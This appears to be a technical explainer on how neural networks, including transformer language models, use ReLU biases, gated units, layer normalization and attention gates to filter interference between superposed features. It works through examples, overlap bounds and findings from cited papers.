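# How Neural Networks Filter Interference Between Superposed Features

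## Background: overlapping features and the two values of a feature

Superposition is the storage of more recoverable features than a neural network layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence mentions a dog", and its value is zero when the property is absent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks and gave the idea its present form. Because the features overlap, a measurement of one also picks up traces of others, called interference. Many of the components that use a feature first put the measurement through a nonlinear function, which can remove some of the interference. The "value" of a feature can therefore mean either the measurement or the number the network goes on to use, and the two often differ.

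### Activations, directions and sparsity

A layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of d numbers, the activation vector h, which is a point in d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the most important such vector is the residual stream. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has its own residual stream, which starts as a vector that represents the token alone. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately, then modify it in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each of these components as taking linear projections of the stream as input and adding its output back to the stream. At any depth, h is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of the earlier components.

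The individual entries of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues made this argument in the 2022 paper using word embeddings, which they put in the same class as the residual stream. One could apply an invertible linear map to a word embedding and the inverse map to the weights that follow, and the model would compute the same thing even though the embedding's entries had changed. It therefore makes more sense to look for features along directions, which can point anywhere in the space. In the classic example from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender had its own direction.

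If every feature has a direction, the activation vector is a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here fᵢ is the value of feature i on this input and wᵢ is its feature direction, which we can take to have length 1. The step from feature values to h is linear, but the values are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text.

Most of the terms in the sum are zero on any given input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. The headline is about tennis, names two players, and describes a championship match, a decisive win and an event in England. The list could be longer, but it would still be tiny compared with the number of things a text might be about. Sparsity means that only a few of the many possible features are nonzero at once.

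The weighted sum is a hypothesis (the "linear representation hypothesis"), and there are reasons to doubt it. First, "feature" has no settled definition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) allows any function of the input text. Elhage and colleagues thought such a definition too loose, since it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and leaned towards properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Second, Peng and colleagues prove that under a natural version of the hypothesis the decomposition into features is essentially unique, and they concede that so strong a conclusion might be taken as evidence against the hypothesis. One reason to do so is that methods that estimate features from activations return different features when only the random seed changes. Third, the survey *Feature Superposition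 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some quantities seem to need more than one direction, or a curved surface. A single projection could not capture the whole value of such a quantity, with or without filtering.

### The raw projection and what it contains

The simplest way to measure feature i is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ. For two vectors of length 1 the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle, −1 if they are opposite. Call the result the raw projection, pᵢ. Since wᵢ·wᵢ = 1, putting the weighted sum in place of h gives

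pᵢ = wᵢ·h = fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)

The first term is the true value. The rest is the interference. Each other active feature contributes its own value times its overlap with wᵢ, and inactive features contribute nothing.

Interference can have either sign. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives an example with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. When two neighbours are both active at 1, the raw projection onto either of them is 1.31. If the two directions were more than 90° apart, the projection would be below 1.

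A network can measure a feature along a direction other than wᵢ. Garg and colleagues distinguish a feature's representation vector, which is wᵢ, from the probe vector that reads it. Suppose "cat" and "happy" have overlapping directions in a plane. A probe for "cat" at right angles to the "happy" direction picks up nothing from "happy", and a probe for "happy" can exclude "cat" in the same way. Interference therefore comes from overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction, not from overlap between the two feature directions themselves.

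Linear probes cannot read all n features without interference when n is greater than the number of dimensions, d. Perfect reading would require a table of overlaps between probes and feature directions with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank n, but vectors in d dimensions can only produce a table of rank d or less. Some interference therefore remains for any choice of linear probes, and only a nonlinear step could remove it.

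### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Shi and colleagues work it through. Place three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Any two of the feature vectors have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5. When feature 1 is active with value 1 and the others are absent, h = w₁. We then apply a ReLU to each raw projection, replacing negative values with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged.

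| Feature | True value | Raw projection | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Features 2 and 3 are absent, so their raw projections of −0.5 are interference from feature 1. The ReLU sets both to 0, which makes all three values exact. The size of the signal doesn't matter, so if feature 1 had the value 7, the projections would be 7, −3.5 and −3.5, and the ReLU would return 7, 0 and 0. As long as only one feature is active, the plane holds three features without loss, although it has room for only two directions at right angles.

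We can call the values in the last column effective activations. A reader is any later component, such as a neuron or an attention head, that takes a projection of the activations as input. The effective activation is the value a given reader outputs after applying its nonlinearity to that projection.

The word "particular" is needed because h has one raw projection onto w₁, but many components may read h, and a feature's effective activation can differ between them. In the example, a neuron that applies a plain ReLU passes on 1 for feature 1, while a neuron that subtracts 0.2 before its ReLU passes on 0.8. For feature 2, both neurons pass on 0, but a component that uses the projection with no nonlinearity would work with −0.5.

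### Room for many directions, and the overlap nobody can avoid

Overlaps are large in a plane but typically much smaller in a high-dimensional space, which is why superposition can work for thousands of features. Suppose we fix one direction and draw a unit vector at random. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. If we use the fixed direction as an axis, the overlap is one of these coordinates, so its typical size is about 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096.

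Large overlaps are also extremely rare. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). This follows from a bound that *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) uses for many features at once. With d = 4,096, one could draw about 28,000 random directions before expecting a single pair to overlap by more than 0.1, and about ten billion before expecting a pair to overlap by more than 0.15. For any fixed limit on overlap, the number of almost orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

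Small overlaps add up, however. With k other features active at value 1 along random directions in d dimensions, the interference has a typical size of √(k/d). Fifty active features in 4,096 dimensions give about 0.11, which seems tolerable against a signal of 1. If all 28,000 were active together, the interference would be about 2.6, and the signal would be lost in it. Sparsity matters so much because it keeps k small. As Vompa points out, an inactive feature also receives slightly more interference than an active one, because every active feature interferes with it, while an active feature receives interference only from the others.

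These estimates assume that feature directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together, but training may not produce such directions. "Christmas" and "December" often appear in the same text, so if their directions are similar, the interference each adds to the other's projection is in the right direction more often than not. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes trained models in which much of the interference between correlated features aligns with the signal in this way. Although interference is always a departure from the true value, some of it may help.

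Can a clever arrangement get rid of overlap altogether? Up to d directions can be mutually at right angles, and after that the answer is no. The argument is short. Write the dot products of all n directions with one another in an n-by-n table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are nonzero, and a total of n spread over at most d numbers has a sum of squares of at least n²/d. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the same total as the squares of the entries. Taking away the n ones on the diagonal leaves squared overlaps that sum to at least n(n − d)/d. There are n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal, and the largest can't be smaller than the average, so

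largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √( (n − d) / (d(n − 1)) )

This is the Welch bound. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.015 or more. The largest overlap among the three directions in the plane is 0.5, which equals the bound, so no other arrangement of three directions in the plane has a smaller largest overlap.

There is some evidence that real models use superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined the final weight matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia). The vocabulary is far larger than the vectors' dimension d, and the mean squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as 1/d as models grew wider. This is consistent with superposition, but random directions would give the same scaling, so the result is little evidence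 of how training arranges the vectors. Output tokens are also at best a stand-in for the features inside a model.

### The nonlinear functions involved

A ReLU is one of several functions that can convert a raw projection into an effective activation. Most of the functions that networks use take one of four forms. In the first two, p is the projection that a reader takes.

- ReLU with a bias: max(0, p + b), where b is a learned number. The output is zero unless p exceeds −b, the reader's threshold.
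- GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU: p·Φ(p), where Φ(p) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below p.
- A gated unit: φ(g·h) × (u·h), where g and u are two learned weight vectors and φ is a nonlinear function such as a sigmoid.
- Layer normalization: γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of h, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

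Unlike the others, layer normalization acts on the whole vector, typically before a reader takes any projection, so the reader measures a rescaled h.

Four kinds of evidence bear on how these functions treat interference. Mathematical analysis gives exact answers, but only for assumed feature directions and statistics. Small trained networks, such as the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, learn their own directions for features that the experimenter supplies, so researchers know the true values and can compare against them. Language models provide a third kind of evidence, but their true features are unknown, so researchers have to work from the weights or from the effects of disturbing the activations. The fourth kind comes from dictionaries of directions learned from activations, mostly by sparse autoencoders. These dictionaries assign a number to every estimated feature, which raises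 the question of which value that number is meant to be.

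## Theory: how a ReLU and a negative bias separate signal from interference

A ReLU sets every negative projection to zero. A negative bias lowers all the projections first, so the ReLU also sets the small positive ones to zero. The three directions in a plane needed no bias because every overlap between them was negative. A layer with thousands of features needs one, and the bias that removes the interference also reduces the true signals.

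### Two features on one line

The effect of the ReLU by itself is easiest to see in a case that Shi and colleagues work through, where two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. Each feature is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) estimates feature 1, and ReLU(−h) estimates feature 2. The best linear estimate of feature 1 is q + h/2.

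| Features present | Probability | h | ReLU estimates of 1 and 2 | Best linear estimate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − q)² | 0 | 0, 0 | q |
| Only 1 | q(1 − q) | 1 | 1, 0 | q + ½ |
| Only 2 | q(1 − q) | −1 | 0, 1 | q − ½ |
| Both | q² | 0 | 0, 0 | q |

The ReLU estimates are wrong only in the last row, where each misses by 1, so the mean squared error for each feature is q². The usual score for such an estimate is R², the share of a feature's variance that the estimate explains. The variance here is q(1 − q), so

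R² = 1 − q² / (q(1 − q)) = 1 − q/(1 − q)

This is 0.89 when each feature is present a tenth of the time and 0.99 when each is present a hundredth of the time. The linear estimate has an R² of exactly ½ at every q. Half of the variance of h comes from feature 2, and a linear map has to use the same slope on both sides of zero, so it can't discard the negative half. Sparsity therefore helps the ReLU and does nothing for the linear estimate. (For common features the order reverses: the two scores cross at q = 1/3.)

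When both features are present with equal values, h is 0, just as it is when both are absent, so nothing computed from h alone can distinguish the two cases. When the values are unequal, the failure is partial. If feature 1 has the value 1 and feature 2 has the value 0.6, then h = 0.4, and the ReLU estimates are 0.4 and 0. The ReLU removes interference from the estimates of absent features, but not from those of present features.

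How much this matters depends on how often the two features are active together. Two features that never occur together, such as "this text is entirely in French" and "this text is entirely in German", could share a line without any error, while two that always occur together would be lost completely.

A ReLU without a bias can filter out interference well only while the overlaps between feature directions are zero or negative. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet this condition, with one opposite pair on each axis. With more than 2d features, some pairs must have positive overlaps, and a single active feature then produces positive projections onto absent features.

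### The size of the interference

How large are those projections? If feature i is absent and k other features are active with value 1 along random directions, its raw projection is a sum of k overlaps, each with mean zero and mean square 1/d. When we square the sum and take the average, the products of two different overlaps vanish, because the directions are independent, and the k squares add up to k/d. The typical size of √(k/d) given earlier is therefore the standard deviation of the interference:

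σ = √(k/d)

If the active features have different values, k/d must be multiplied by their mean squared value. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) also replaces 1/d with the Welch minimum for the mean squared overlap, (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The two are almost equal when features far outnumber dimensions. A sum of many small, independent terms is approximately normally distributed, and the estimates below rely on this.

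In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100,000 features are active with value 1 in a 10,000-dimensional space, so σ is 0.07. About half of the 99,950 absent features have a positive projection, so a plain ReLU would output positive values for about 50,000 features that aren't in the input. These false values average only 0.056, but their squares add up to about 250, compared with 50 for the true signals. The ReLU only halves this interference total, which would be about 500 without it. The remaining interference is also all positive, so it no longer averages out to zero. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) describes this as a one-sided drift.

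### What the bias adds

With a bias of −0.5, each reader passes on only the part of a projection above 0.5. An absent feature fires falsely when its interference exceeds that threshold. The number of false positives depends on how many standard deviations the threshold is from zero.

| Dimensions | σ | Threshold ÷ σ | Absent features that fire, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 1,270 |
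| 2,000 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 78 |
| 4,000 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 7.1 | 0.00000008 |

In 10,000 dimensions, a false positive occurs about once in 13 million inputs. The rate falls this steeply because the tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2σ²) for a threshold t. With these numbers that expression equals exp(−d/400), so doubling the width d squares it.

In 1,000 dimensions the readers would produce about 25 false positives for every true positive. A more negative bias that raised the threshold to 0.9 would cut the false positives from 1,270 to about 3, but the readers would then miss about 16 of the 50 present features, because interference lowers those features' projections below 0.9. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that a threshold can separate present from absent features perfectly only if every absent feature scores below every present one. Changing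 the bias can't make this true, because it shifts all the scores without changing their order. In 1,000 dimensions the highest projection among the absent features is typically about 0.95, and the lowest among the present ones is about 0.5.

The bias of an ordinary ReLU neuron is also constant, so the neuron cannot by itself adjust its threshold as the interference varies from input to input. In 10,000 dimensions, raising the number of active features from 50 to 200 doubles the standard deviation of the interference, and about 20 absent features would then exceed the threshold of 0.5. As one remedy, in an image-denoising network, Janjušević, Khalilian-Gourtani and Wang (2021), in *CDLNet*, made each threshold depend on the estimated noise level of the image, and the network then worked almost as well at noise levels outside its training range.

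### How high the threshold has to be

The tail formula also gives the threshold that a layer needs. With n features, the expected number of false positives is at most about n·exp(−t²/2σ²). This falls to 1 when

t = σ√(2 ln n)

The necessary threshold is directly proportional to the interference, so halving the width raises the threshold by 41%. It grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100,000 features to 10 million raises it by 18%. With 100,000 features, the factor for feature count is 4.8. The threshold would then have to be 0.34 in 10,000 dimensions, well below the signal of 1, but 1.07 in 1,000 dimensions, which is above the signal.

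A threshold of ½ is halfway between the values of an absent feature and a present one. Setting ½ = √(k/d)·√(2 ln n) gives a width of d = 8k ln n, or about 4,600 dimensions in the example.

This calculation treats interference as exactly normal, and Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, replace it with a proof. Their features take only the values 0 and 1 and are active independently with the same probability, k/n. Each reader has a bias of −½ with a small correction for the average interference, and it doubles its output after the ReLU. The reading is correct if the remaining interference is smaller than ½ for every feature at once. For unit-length directions spread evenly over the space, this happens with probability at least 1 − ε as long as

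k ≤ d × ( 1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6 )

where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. The first term has the same factor of 8 as the rough calculation. For k = 50 and a 1% chance of failure, it alone would require about 6,700 dimensions.

The second term is a serious restriction, though. In the example, μ would have to be below 0.015, but the largest overlap among 100,000 random directions in 10,000 dimensions is about 0.06. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for random directions at this size, even though the normal approximation predicts almost no errors. If the directions could reach the Welch bound of 0.0095, the guarantee would cover up to 58 active features. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so random directions may still work without meeting it.

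Both results concern typical combinations of features, and an unlucky combination can cause far more interference. In 10,000 dimensions, about 13 active features can push an absent feature over the threshold of ½ if their directions are the ones that overlap most with its own. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a guarantee covering every combination allows only about √d active features, compared with about d/ln n for nearly all combinations. Their example has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every pair overlapping by 1/7 in absolute value. Their worst-case theorem covers combinations of up to three features in this example, but a threshold of 6/7 also gives the correct result for the particular combination of six that they plot.

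The difference matters for real data if related features have similar directions and tend to occur together. Combinations that would be very rare among random directions could then be common.

### What the subtraction costs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues made the features in that theorem either fully on or fully off to exclude small nonzero values. The bias distorts values in between, even without interference. Suppose a reader with a threshold of 0.5 doubles its output so that a value of 1 still comes out as 1. A value of 0.75 then comes out as 0.5.

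| True value | After subtracting 0.5 and applying the ReLU | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The loss of size in the middle column is called shrinkage. Doubling restores only the value 1.0. The feature at 0.4 has become zero, so rescaling this reader's output can't recover it. The feature at 0.6 was 60% as strong as the one at 1.0 and now appears to be 20% as strong. Values above 1 come out too large, so 1.5 becomes 2.0. The effective activation preserves the order of the surviving features but distorts the ratios between them.

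Doubling also doubles any interference left on the features that are present. According to a second part of the theorem, if the output must be within δ of the true value, the interference has to stay below δ/2, and the number of features that can be active together falls with δ². Leaving aside the term for the largest overlap, a tolerance of 0.1 requires a hundred times the width that detection alone does. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes the same distinction between detecting features and recovering their values. A linear reader of more features than dimensions can never recover all their magnitudes exactly, but a threshold on its output can identify exactly which features are active.

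Rescaling a reading multiplies its signal and its interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Borobia and colleagues illustrate this with three directions 120° apart. Reading them with gains of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 reduces the largest overlap in the readings from 1/2 to 1/20, which seems far below the Welch bound. Once each reading is scaled back to a gain of 1, the largest overlap is 1/2 again. Improving the ratio of signal to interference requires a better linear probe or a nonlinear step.

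Proportional shrinkage can still help keep the total error small. The network in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) was trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features, but it returned active ones at about 0.81 of their correct size. According to the paper, shrinking the outputs for active features also shrinks the leaks into the outputs of absent ones, which are far more numerous. Unlike subtraction, this kind of shrinkage preserves the ratios between features.

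### Soft and hard thresholding

A ReLU with a negative bias does the same thing as soft thresholding in signal processing, provided the features are never negative. Soft thresholding sets a number to zero if its size is below a threshold and otherwise moves it towards zero by the amount of the threshold. For features that are never negative, only the positive side is needed, and that is a ReLU with a bias. The alternative, hard thresholding, also sets everything below the threshold to zero but leaves everything above it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, it would turn true values of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 into 0, 0.6 and 1.0.

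One reason a network might still use soft thresholding is that the errors that get through are smaller. Interference just above the threshold comes out of a soft threshold as a number near zero, and out of a hard one as a number above 0.5. In the 1,000-dimensional example, both rules let through the same 1,270 false features. Their average size is 0.08 under the soft rule, or 0.16 after doubling, and 0.58 under the hard rule. The squares of the false values add up to about 56 for the soft rule with doubling and about 430 for the hard rule. In 10,000 dimensions, false positives are so rare that this advantage disappears, and hard thresholding is more accurate because it neither distorts values nor doubles the remaining interference.

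The other reason is continuity. A hard threshold at 0.5 turns 0.499 into 0 but leaves 0.501 unchanged, so a tiny disturbance near the threshold can change the output by about half a unit. The jump also makes training by gradient descent harder, because gradient descent adjusts a parameter according to how the error changes when the parameter changes slightly. For a single input, moving the threshold slightly usually has no effect on the output and occasionally changes it abruptly.

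ReLU neurons can nevertheless come close to hard thresholding if two of them work together. Consider

6·ReLU(p − 0.5) − 5·ReLU(p − 0.6)

where p is the raw projection. The result is 0 up to p = 0.5, rises steeply to 0.6 at p = 0.6, and equals p from there on. Between 0.5 and 0.6 any disturbance comes out six times as large, so a continuous version of the rule is still very sensitive near the threshold. It follows that shrinkage is a property of a single ReLU reader and need not affect everything the network computes from a feature. Gated units offer another way round it, since one projection can determine whether a signal passes and another how large it is. Shrinkage also affects the numbers that sparse autoencoders assign to features.

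### The best bias for the job

A higher threshold lets through less interference but causes more shrinkage, so there should be a best compromise. Guo, Liu and Gore calculate it for Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder, which compresses n feature values into d dimensions and reads each one back with a ReLU and a bias. They minimize the mean squared error, with all features equally important. Each feature is active independently with the same small probability, so k features are active on average, and an active feature's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2.

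They write the bias as b = −βσ, so that β is the threshold in standard deviations of the interference. The error per feature then has two main parts that depend on β. The first is the interference that gets through on absent features, which falls roughly like exp(−β²/2). The second is the damage to active features, which grows like β² but has a weight of only k/n, because active features are so rare. When n/k is very large, the two balance at

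β = √(2 ln(n/k))

The best bias is therefore proportional to the standard deviation of the interference, and it slowly gets stronger as features become rarer. For 100,000 features with 50 active, the formula gives β = 3.9, compared with the 4.8 needed to keep the expected number of false positives below one. The threshold can be lower because mean squared error penalizes tiny false values only slightly.

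Even 3.9 is too high for a problem of this size, because the formula holds only in a limit that is still far away. Solving the underlying equation numerically gives β of about 3.0. In 10,000 dimensions, the bias is then about −0.25, and about 135 absent features fire on a typical input, more than the 50 that are present. These false activations average only 0.02. By the same equations, the mean squared error is about 270 times smaller than with a ReLU and no bias. A reader whose bias minimizes mean squared error can therefore be a poor guide to which features are present if every nonzero output counts as a detection.

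The calculation also shows that the error from shrinkage is proportional to the variance of the active values. The network can compensate for the subtraction by making its feature vectors slightly longer, which raises the signal as the doubling did earlier. If every active feature had the same value, one scale factor would restore all of them, and to leading order the bias would add no error. When the values differ, no single factor can restore them all. In the example, the network multiplies a true value by about 1.18 and subtracts 0.25. It returns 4/3 correctly, turns 1 into 0.94 and 2 into 2.12, and outputs zero for values below about 0.2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues could place their threshold at ½ without this error because their features had only one nonzero value.

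The formula assumes that many features are active, but far fewer than there are dimensions, which keeps the interference small compared with the signal. The 1,000-dimensional example strains that assumption. The formula also applies only to features that the network represents. Guo and colleagues found that below a critical width, which grows roughly like k ln(n/k), the trained networks barely represented some features and used the space for the others.

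The normal distribution is also an approximation, but this one was checked against networks trained with 10,000 features and feature vectors of equal length. The variance of the overlaps equalled the theoretical minimum, as assumed. The distribution was close to normal in narrow networks but became lopsided as the width approached the number of features, with fewer large positive values than a normal distribution has. Only large positive interference gets past the bias, so training had reduced the harmful part. The normal approximation therefore overstates the error in such networks, and calculations like the ones above probably overstate the number of false positives too.

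Equal and independent probabilities are the least realistic assumptions. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones got more room, had less interference and needed a weaker bias. The only correlations they considered make all features interchangeable, which excludes clusters of related words. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes such a cluster in one of its trained autoencoders, where related words raise the projection of "Christmas". In 81% of the validation texts that contain "Christmas", this brings the reading closer to the correct value of 1. The same words also raise the projection when "Christmas" is absent, so the network needs a negative bias to prevent a false positive. That bias makes the reading too low when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context, without related words to offset it.

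## Gates, attention and layer normalization as filters

The neurons in the previous section compare one projection with a constant threshold. In most recent language models, gated units make the response to a projection also depend on a second projection, and layer normalization makes it depend on the spread of the whole activation vector. Attention heads combine vectors from many tokens, so they can also filter by giving some tokens more weight than others.

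### One projection for the gate and one for the size

A gated unit outputs φ(g·h) × (u·h), where φ is a nonlinear function. We call g·h the gate projection and u·h the size projection, because u·h supplies the size of the output. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the two versions that recent language models use. SwiGLU, used in Llama and OLMo, outputs Swish(g·h) × (u·h). Swish(p) is p times the sigmoid of p, and the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. GeGLU, used in Gemma, uses GELU instead of Swish.

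| Case | Gate projection | Size projection | ReLU of the size projection | SwiGLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference in both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Signal in both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Gate nearly closed | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Gate open, interference in the size projection | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.29 |

When both projections contain only interference of 0.1, the SwiGLU unit outputs about 0.005, because Swish roughly halves a small input and multiplying by the other projection then shrinks the result tenfold. A signal of 1 in both projections produces an output about 140 times as large as this interference, compared with ten times as large for a plain ReLU.

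An interference of 0.1 is realistic for the earlier example with 10,000 dimensions and 50 of 100,000 features active, where the interference along a direction of length 1 had a standard deviation of 0.07. Suppose g and u are at right angles to each other and each is at 45° to the direction of the feature they read. Each needs a length of √2 to give a reading of 1 when the feature has the value 1, and this raises the standard deviation to 0.1. The squares of the false outputs for all the absent features then add up to about 2.5, compared with 27 for the true signals. For plain ReLUs, which had no bias, like the gated units here, the totals were 250 for the false outputs and 50 for the true signals.

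The advantage is limited to absent features. If a feature is present with the value 1 and each projection contains an extra 0.1 of interference, the output is 0.91 instead of 0.73, an error of 24%, compared with 10% for a plain ReLU. An open gate also lets through whatever is in the size projection and can amplify it, as in the last row of the table.

The unit also distorts sizes if both projections read the same feature. True values of 0.5, 1 and 2 come out as 0.16, 0.73 and 3.5. To preserve the ratios, the gate has to depend on something other than the feature's size, such as a different feature that indicates whether a verb is likely to come next. Alternatively, a sigmoid gate can saturate. With a gate of sigmoid(10p − 5) and p itself as the size projection, 0.1 comes out as 0.002, 1 as 0.99 and 2 as 2.0, which is close to hard thresholding. Gated sparse autoencoders similarly separate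 whether a feature is present from how large it is.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of the MLP neurons in 12 trained models and found that the gate and size vectors of most neurons are nearly at right angles. Two such vectors can still detect the same concept, just as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles to each other but both at 45° to (1, 1). If both projections have to be positive, the neuron responds in a quarter of the plane instead of half, so the gate filters out some inputs that the size vector alone would let through. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, a neuron in OLMo-7B promotes the word "well" when both of its vectors indicate that "well" is already a likely continuation, as it is after "Oh".

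Another neuron in the same model may actively cancel interference. It adds the direction for "again" when the activation vector has a negative component along that direction. Gerstner and Schütze hypothesize that such a component can arise for reasons unrelated to "again" when there are more concepts than dimensions, and that the neuron corrects it. They chose their examples because they were easy to interpret, and the angles between weight vectors do not measure how much interference a second check removes on real text.

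### Leakage near zero, and thresholds without a bias

GELU and Swish have no exact threshold. Near zero, both pass interference of either sign at about half its size. A GELU turns a projection of 0.07 into 0.037 and one of −0.07 into −0.033, while a ReLU gives 0.07 and 0. A GELU neuron without a bias is therefore almost linear for small projections and filters very little.

A GELU neuron can filter interference well with a bias of about −0.75, where the GELU curve has its minimum and is flat. At that bias, interference of 0.1 changes the output by only 0.002, while a signal of 1 changes it by 0.32. The neuron outputs −0.17 instead of 0 for an absent feature, but later layers can subtract a constant. Larger weights also help. If a network multiplies the input to a GELU by 10 and divides the output by 10, the result stays within 0.017 of a ReLU.

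The leak can be useful. After the word "once", "again" is a plausible continuation, and the "again" neuron receives a slightly negative gate projection. A ReLU gate would output zero, but Swish outputs a small negative number, so the neuron adds more of the "again" direction.

The type of interference also matters. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, when feature B is active and feature A is not, from simultaneous interference, when both are active. To handle alternating interference, a neuron that detects A only has to tell a high projection from a low one, which a GELU does fairly easily. With simultaneous interference, the neuron should respond equally to a medium projection (A alone) and a high one (A and B), but not to a low one (B alone). This is much harder because a GELU's output keeps rising between the medium and high projections. According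 to the paper, toy models tolerate alternating interference and seem to avoid superposition where simultaneous interference would be high.

Many gated layers have no bias. OLMo has neither biases in its MLP layers nor learned parameters in its layer normalization, so any threshold would have to come from elsewhere. The multiplication already suppresses small inputs, though without a definite cut-off. A network can also construct a bias by giving the gate vector a negative overlap with a component of the activation vector that is the same on every input. Or the gate vector could have negative overlaps with the particular features that would otherwise cause false positives. Only the constant component acts as the fixed threshold of the previous section. We cannot determine how much each mechanism contributes from Gerstner and Schütze's comparison of weight vectors.

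### Gates on what an attention head reads

An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of their value vectors. These vectors are linear projections of the tokens' activation vectors (and are unrelated to feature values). The weights depend nonlinearly on the tokens, so a head can almost ignore an irrelevant one. But when it does attend to a token, it scales the interference in that token's value vector by the same weight as the signal.

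Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested two gates that multiply each value vector v by a number between 0 and 1. The norm gate computes this number from the length of v:

gate = sigmoid( 8 × (‖v‖/√d − τ) )

Here d is the head dimension and τ is a learned threshold, so short vectors shrink and long ones pass. The projection gate is sigmoid(w·v + b), with a learned direction w and bias b, so it can respond to what the vector contains.

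Wang first tested a single attention head with 64 dimensions on a synthetic task. The load, or number of features per dimension, was 1, 2, 4 or 8. At a load of 1 the feature directions were at right angles, so only the higher loads involved superposition. Each sequence had 64 items with one feature each, and the head had to report which of 16 relevant features were present. Most items contained an irrelevant feature. The keys, which determine the attention weights, were random tags, so the head could not tell from them which items to ignore. The error grew rapidly with the load when there was no gate, but with the norm gate it came close to the error of a head trained with the irrelevant items already removed.

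The features all had vectors of length 1, so a gate that depends only on length cannot separate them until their lengths differ. One plausible way to make them differ is for the head to project every item onto the 16-dimensional space that the relevant features span. A relevant feature then keeps its full length, while a random irrelevant one shrinks to about √(16/64) = 0.5, so a threshold between these two lengths can separate them.

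The norm gate removed irrelevant items but did not reduce the interference within relevant ones, because multiplying a vector by one number cannot change its ratio of signal to interference. The gate's advantage disappeared when the keys encoded each item's content, because the head could then give irrelevant items low attention weights.

In language models, a gate has a second possible benefit. Attention weights must add up to 1, so an ordinary head must output something, and a gate can partly fix this by shrinking every value vector. To separate the two effects, Wang gave the heads an extra option with a value of zero, called a sink, and then measured how much adding a gate changed the loss, in nats. A lower loss means the model predicts the next token better.

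| Model size (parameters) | Gain from adding a norm gate | Gain from adding a projection gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| 50 million | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| 124 million | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 350 million | 0.008 | 0.009 |

These gains are averages over three training runs, and they are small compared with the total loss, which is about 3 at the largest model size. The norm gate's gains grow with model size, although the standard error at 350 million parameters is 0.004.

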